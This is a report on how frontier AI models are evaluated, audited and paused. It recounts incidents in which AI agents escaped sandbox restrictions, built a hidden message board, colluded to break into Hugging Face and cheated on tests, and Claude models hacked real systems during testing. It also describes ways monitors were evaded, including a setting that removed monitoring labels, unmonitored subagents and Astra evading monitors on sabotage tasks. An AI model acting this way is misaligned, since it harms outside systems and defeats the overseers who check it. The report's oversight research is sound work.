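METR looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It used an AI system to review the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. The method is sensible,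 but it depends on the developer's answers being accurate and on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour.

### Abilities added after the test

Training a model further after a pre-release test can change the abilities that the test measured. METR researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on a small number of examples in which the written reasoning had to follow instructions, then tested them on unrelated tasks. METR reported that the models' average score for controlling their own reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The new score is still low, but if a developer had tested one of these models before the fine-tuning and concluded that it could hardly control its visible reasoning, that result would have been out of date.

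Better tools can have a similar effect without any training. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and manages its steps. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the practical improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than from better models. The claim is hard to check because both companies also released better models in those months. The post's complaint that METR did not test these harnesses is at best partly fair, because METR had published measurements using both in February 2026.

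The problem is worst for models with published weights, because anyone can train them further or build new tools around them, and the developer cannot require another test.

### How developers allow for these errors

Developers have three main ways to compensate for what a pre-release test misses. They can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, repeat the tests, and watch what happens after release.

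Anthropic left a margin when it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed CB-1 without proving that it had. But when progress is fast, even a margin that looks generous can disappear between two rounds of tests. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a developer tests every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 between tests. Allowing for a measurement error of 2.3 as well brings the factor to about seven. If a company decided that a model would be dangerous once it could do a month of skilled software work, or about 160 hours, it would have to act at a measured horizon of about 22 hours, which the best public models have already passed. This threshold is hypothetical, and software tasks are a poor guide to biological risk.

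Testing more often reduces the first factor but not the second. It also can't fix a test that has become too easy for the model or that the model recognises as a test.

Monitoring after release shows a developer how people actually use a model, including in ways that no tester thought of, but the developer can't monitor copies that others have downloaded. Monitoring also works only once misuse has started, so it is better suited to harms that take many attempts than to a single successful attack.

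### Harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025, METR rejected the assumption, shared by all three replies, that danger begins at release. METR noted that companies use their most capable models internally. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. A test scheduled just before release comes too late to prevent any of this, some of which could happen even during training.

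METR compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before they are used. METR wanted the same for AI that might automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It added that a company that develops a model in secret and announces it only at release may expose members of the public to a risk they don't know about and have not agreed to.

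When METR published the argument, a reader could reasonably have objected that its examples were hypothetical. The analogy to pathogens also had a weak point, because a pathogen is dangerous whether or not anyone tests it, while an AI model in training can do nothing outside its computer unless it has some way out. Agents at OpenAI found such a way out in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

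In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training exercises, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no means of contacting one another. Some got around both restrictions and began using a shared internal service as an improvised message board. In early July their activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also cleared the board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders who handled the failure did not know about the board, although another OpenAI team had seen signs of it in May.

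The agents soon built a new one. They were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. This account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

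The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI investigated the attack with advice from outside security firms. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' conduct for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Each of the 700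 had its own task, and nobody had set them up as a team. Many acted mainly to help other agents, even when this did nothing for their own task.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and training rewarded some of them for it. The test also added pressure. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read about the public version of the test, which also checks how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

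Some agents left the board for ethical reasons, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that tested a handful of agents one at a time might have happened to pick the ones that refused.

The outside inquiry had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their findings about what the agents under investigation wrote to each other are probably firmer than any conclusion about why the model behaved as it did.

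A release-day test could not have prevented the incident because the main model, which OpenAI was keeping for research, had no release day. The problem began during training and reached Hugging Face during an evaluation of the kind developers run to decide which safeguards a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did intend for customers, played a smaller part by repeating one of the attacks and copying private data into a public dataset. METR's *Updates* list a pre-release evaluation of that model dated 26 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

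Testing the finished product could even have been misleading. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than a hundred when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. This lowers the risk to customers, but a test of the version they receive could greatly understate the danger from the version running inside the company with fewer safeguards.

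The episode did little damage and hurt nobody, and opinions differ on how alarming it was. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and worried that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The forecast is speculative, but the investigations' findings fit the more modest claim that the outcome depended more on the agents' limited abilities than on OpenAI's controls.

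### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

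The configuration mistake does not fully explain the models' behaviour, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were doing what the testers had asked in what the testers had told them was a safe place, but the assessment judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

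In these incidents, the models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse than they should have. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If developers routinely tell models that nothing in a test is real, a model may learn to dismiss signs that something is real.

As at OpenAI, the testing itself caused the harm, so a later test could not have undone it. To prevent it, someone had to check the network connection before the first run. Axios reported that Meta had also disclosed that a model hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

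### Testing before staff use the model

The incidents strengthen METR's case for acting earlier, but they also show why running tests for dangerous abilities earlier is not enough. The tests would be run on a less finished model, perhaps with fewer safeguards, so a company has to secure its test environment before it can learn much from them.

A company also can't run a full evaluation on every version of a model if each evaluation takes a week or two. It could run a few quick tests at intervals and a fuller set before giving the model to staff or connecting it to internal systems. Researchers would then have to wait to use the model, and that delay matters to a company in a close race. A model that passes could still be dangerous. At OpenAI, the behaviour grew during training and became far more dangerous once hundreds of agents could pool their work. A test of one agent would not have measured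 that increase in danger.

Continuous monitoring can catch some of what pre-release tests miss. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in any training or testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its most capable models, the rule extends to all internal use with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

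That estimate is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would work in a new incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. Outsiders could find these only because OpenAI gave them access, which is the main argument for embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

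Evaluators have started to apply the same caution to their own work. In September, METR researchers described a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes during a test and can block it. They published the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each, and the gaps that remain.

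## Who should do the testing, and with how much access?

A developer can test its own model earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the weights, the training records and the people who built the model. But the developer also loses money when a bad result delays a release. Most leading developers therefore let outsiders do some of the testing, though the developers largely set the terms.

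| Tester | What it usually sees | Who pays | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | The developer | Whatever it chooses, subject to the law | Yes |
| Government institute | The model before release, often with fewer safeguards | Taxpayers | Whatever its agreement with the developer allows | No |
| Non-profit evaluator | The model through a remote connection, and occasionally internal systems | Donors or the developer | Its own report, often after the developer has removed sensitive details | No |
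| Commercial or licensed auditor | Whatever its contract or the law provides | Usually the developer | Whatever its contract or the law provides | No |

An outside tester who finds something alarming can tell the developer, and perhaps the public, but the developer decides how to respond. Governments have other ways to hold a model back, and the United States has used them since June 2026, but its testing institute itself has no power to hold a model back.

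In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts examine developers' confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as accountants do with a company's books. They argue that it would not be enough for developers to publish more of their own results, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

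### Government institutes

The main American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

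Under the new agreements, CAISI can test the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

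The best argument for a government tester is that officials can check a model's answers against classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which a company or charity would not normally have.

The agreements are voluntary, however, and the announcement mentions neither a power to block a release nor a duty to publish results. Outsiders can't tell from the total of forty evaluations how many found a serious problem or led a company to change anything.

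CAISI has jobs besides testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the centre's new name, lists assessments of foreign models and work to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These aims make the centre a less obviously neutral judge of American models, even if they never influence a test. Its priorities can also change with the government's. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directions from the commerce secretary, and it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That may leave the more speculative danger of loss of control to other testers.

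Britain's AI Security Institute is also publicly funded and depends on developers' consent, since no British law requires a company to hand over a model. Developers who consent may still give testers very little time, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From ordinary queries to model internals

A tester can have excellent access in one respect and poor access in another. In a January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish how much of the model the tester can access, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the tester has.

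With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions and reads its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can inspect all of the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers passed between layers as it processes a request), and train the model further.

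Charnock and colleagues define three access levels based on these and the amount of information provided. They hope the levels will help companies and regulators agree on what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice requires but does not define.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
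| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Access to a helpful-only version of the model, without the usual safeguards, is separate from access to the model's internals and may matter more for tests of dangerous abilities.

Training records can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer displays. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that while OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can stop writing such comments without changing how it behaves, so a tester who sees only the final version could miss the problem. Talking to staff is also useful, because they know which of the company's written procedures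 people actually follow.

Deeper access gives testers more to steal or misuse. Testers can sometimes work out details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities alone. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably control these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and interfaces that let testers analyse a model without holding its weights. Some of the more elaborate tools need work. For example, secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for this kind of analysis, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

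Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of their four levels, AAL-1, matches the best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so for now even a good outside audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

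### How much access does an audit need?

Developers resist giving deep access, so it would help to know when an auditor can manage without it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits, varying how much access the auditor had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make (its data) and how much computing power it had.

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers, using only the resources allotted to it, and scored it on examples it had not seen. They ran every combination of resources 64 times, varying the random choices. If two combinations gave the same score, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

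In the first task, the probe estimated how unfair a classifier was, a classifier being a program that sorts cases into categories. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers and measured the unfairness of each as the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Bigger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of access makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

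The second task simulated a dishonest developer that sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random fake response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe had access only to the final predictions, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. On average, access to the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08, access to the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data made little difference.

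The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' hidden layers averaged 0.90. A probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.92, and increasing the number of transcripts to 3,000 raised the score to 0.98. Adding more layers made almost no difference. An auditor negotiating with a reluctant developer might therefore ask for one layer and plenty of data before asking for full access.

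The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on, in which the model was following an instruction to deceive, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the scores on new kinds of lie slightly worse. The weakness on unfamiliar lies is the most worrying result for safety audits, because an auditor looking for deception in a new model won't have a collection of that model's lies to train on.

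The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five numbers as input, and none of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, so the results don't show how much access a test for biological weapons abilities needs. But they are good reason to doubt any rule that sets one level of access for every audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even testers with full access to a model's internals learn little about how the company uses the model in its own work. To examine this, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

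METR found that changing a single setting could remove the label that marked activity for monitoring, so the monitor would probably ignore the agent. It called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left subagents, the helpers an agent can start, unmonitored, and simple tricks that reliably fooled the monitor. However, the assessment was a one-off, and METR's account doesn't cover whether staff responded properly to the monitor's alerts.

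The second assessment was the inquiry into the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It was planned for two days at OpenAI's offices but took six, and using AI to analyze the evidence cost about $400,000 in credits. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

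Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become continuous. Their proposal covers monitoring internal agents, limiting what those agents can access, and checking whether models stay aligned from training through use. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and control its text, although the developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

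Other industries already have embedded outside inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors are government officials with legal powers, whereas an evaluator embedded at an AI company is there by invitation.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. To their knowledge, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the security controls on internal agents. Staff may move sensitive conversations to places where evaluators can't see them, and evaluators who stay too long may grow too close to the people they assess. A court might also force an evaluator to hand over its findings, which creates a legal risk only for companies that volunteer.

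Charnock and colleagues suggest that an exit clause could reassure developers by letting them withdraw before the findings are published. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the findings the public most needs to see.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an embedded outside team. The team would have ongoing access, with desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Later that month, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic moved quickly, but it chose the firm itself, and companies and evaluators are already arguing about what embedded evaluators may publish.

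### Licensed auditors

Several American states are trying to create auditors whose standing does not depend on an invitation from the developer. These independent verification organisations are expert bodies officially licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly lawmakers have taken up the idea.

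In September 2026, California passed the first law to classify and regulate these organisations. They will need a state designation by 2028, but the law does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme that can select up to five of them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In Congress, a draft bill from June would make CAISI the main licensing body, and a bill introduced in July would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

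Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think it is moving faster than the work needed to make it succeed. Methods for evaluating AI are still immature, and states have not agreed on what an auditor should check. Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the auditor examined, which would prevent a developer from presenting approval of one model as approval of its successor. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

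The value of a licence depends on the body that grants it. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking, and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This new body could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors well before the Illinois requirement takes effect. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

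1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

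The accord originally had no deadlines. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October. The task force agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December to set up its internal team and hire its external auditor, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Minimum standards for oversight are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on the White House statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set a January date for board reviews.

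The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start work without agreed standards.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of the four layers gives an outsider a say over whether a model goes on sale. The board committee comes closest because a board can overrule managers, but its members still answer to shareholders.

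The accord could still make a practical difference. If all six companies comply, each will have an outside auditor examining its internal controls, which no frontier developer had until 2026. The value of these audits will depend on the auditors' contracts, particularly on whether auditors can test the controls directly or only read the company's description of them.

### The price of independence

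An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. A non-profit that takes no fee avoids this problem but still needs the developer to invite it back. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the company controls the terms in both cases. One remedy is to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, for example by having developers pay into a common fund and letting another body choose the auditors. None of the accord's six signatories has to do anything like this before hiring an auditor in December.

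Stricter rules on independence would also shrink a small pool of qualified evaluators. A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from joining a developer for some time after they assess it, makes the job less attractive to people developers would want to hire. Rotating evaluators keeps them from growing too close to a company, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would rule out too many qualified people, and would rather have evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest. That seems right for now, since an evaluator with no ties but little expertise would be easy to fool.

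The shortage also forces choices about what to test. Evaluators who move into a company's offices may have to give up some of their pre-release testing and research. Government institutes are better placed to run tests that need classified knowledge, and developers can run routine question sets themselves if an outsider checks a sample. Non-profits could then spend more time testing companies' internal monitoring and security, where the March assessment at Anthropic found flaws that the company had missed.

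Developers have a stronger case for limiting what evaluators publish than for limiting what they see. Remote testing can require a developer to send access credentials over the internet, where someone may steal them. An evaluator in the developer's offices can use a company laptop in a supervised room and take nothing away. If the contract also requires a cooling-off period before the evaluator can work for a competitor, that evaluator may pose less risk to the developer's secrets than its own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

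## When must a company hold a model back?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model means little until the company has decided which result would make it stop, which activities would stop, who would decide, what would let the work resume, and what would excuse it from stopping at all. A loose answer to any one of these can make the promise ineffective, even if the other answers are strict.

### The parts of a pause rule

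The trigger for holding a model back is usually a capability threshold, but the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had to show that a model was well below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group instead reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If there is doubt, the group can decide either way or ask for more research.

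A rule can stop general release, internal deployment or training, and the right choice depends on the danger. If a model lacks a misuse filter, delaying release may be enough, because the filter matters once strangers can use the model. Delaying release may not be enough if security is poor, because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an unfinished filter blocked release but not training, while inadequate security required the company to pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed protecting. If nothing else worked, Anthropic would take a released model off the market or delete the weights.

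OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, both concern severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI won't release it without adequate safeguards. If the danger is cyberattack, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and the restrictions apply to its development as well.

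The condition for resuming determines how long a pause lasts. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance as the required safeguards. For example, the company could block the model's answers on a dangerous subject or have a weaker model answer instead. Anthropic therefore expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model. OpenAI's condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% might both pass, depending on who is judging.

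The table compares the last Anthropic policy that had a general pause rule, Anthropic's latest version (3.4, from July 2026) and OpenAI's framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach. The middle column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part of the rule | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
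|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses a threshold, or Anthropic cannot show that it is well below | A "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead over rivals or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement |
| What stops | "model deployment and further scaling" | "AI development and deployment as needed" | High: release. Critical: "halt further development" |
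| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| Condition for resuming | Required safeguards, or interim measures that give equal assurance | A "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or loss of the lead; where rivals are safe, matching them | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; at Critical, OpenAI must also have specified the standard |
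| Exception | A rival crosses the threshold without equivalent safeguards | None separately, because rivals' conduct is part of the trigger | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |

In all three texts, the people who normally decide on a pause are also responsible for the company's revenue. Only Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from both management and the board, and only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks posed by rivals.

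In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind and Meta had conditions for halting both deployment and development, but Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment. A company whose conditions cover only deployment could keep using a dangerous model internally and training its successor while it finished the safeguards.

### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

OpenAI had to apply the Critical part of its framework for the first time in August 2026. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in this area if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can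 plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. In August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and monitored the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The partial pause was arguably consistent with the framework, because OpenAI had so far decided only that Astra might be Critical.

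That decision came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws in a browser component, it found and used two that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a well-protected operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

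In OpenAI's public announcements, Astra was never both officially Critical and lacking adequate safeguards, so the halt clause never formally applied. OpenAI still held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, not a test result. It restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements and continued to hold back some smaller runs.

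The case also shows how much depends on the interpretation of "sufficiently minimize". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had tried in 56% of tests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. When testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI weighed the improvements against this weakness and decided to release the model. Its framework sets no threshold for refusals or missed alerts that would have required it to hold Astra back.

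### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 contained the clearest pause promise that any developer had made. The company agreed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The policy arranged these procedures in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures for more dangerous models.

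Anthropic's policy allowed an exception from the beginning, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

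Other parts of the rule became more flexible too. The October 2024 version replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Each revision made the policy easier to satisfy, but Anthropic gave reasons for each, and some were good. For example, it argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous biological help through a jailbreak than by recruiting an employee to steal the weights.

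Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

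The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards in its own plan. It moved security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves to the industry recommendations, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

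Two promises to delay remain, both in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily wait.

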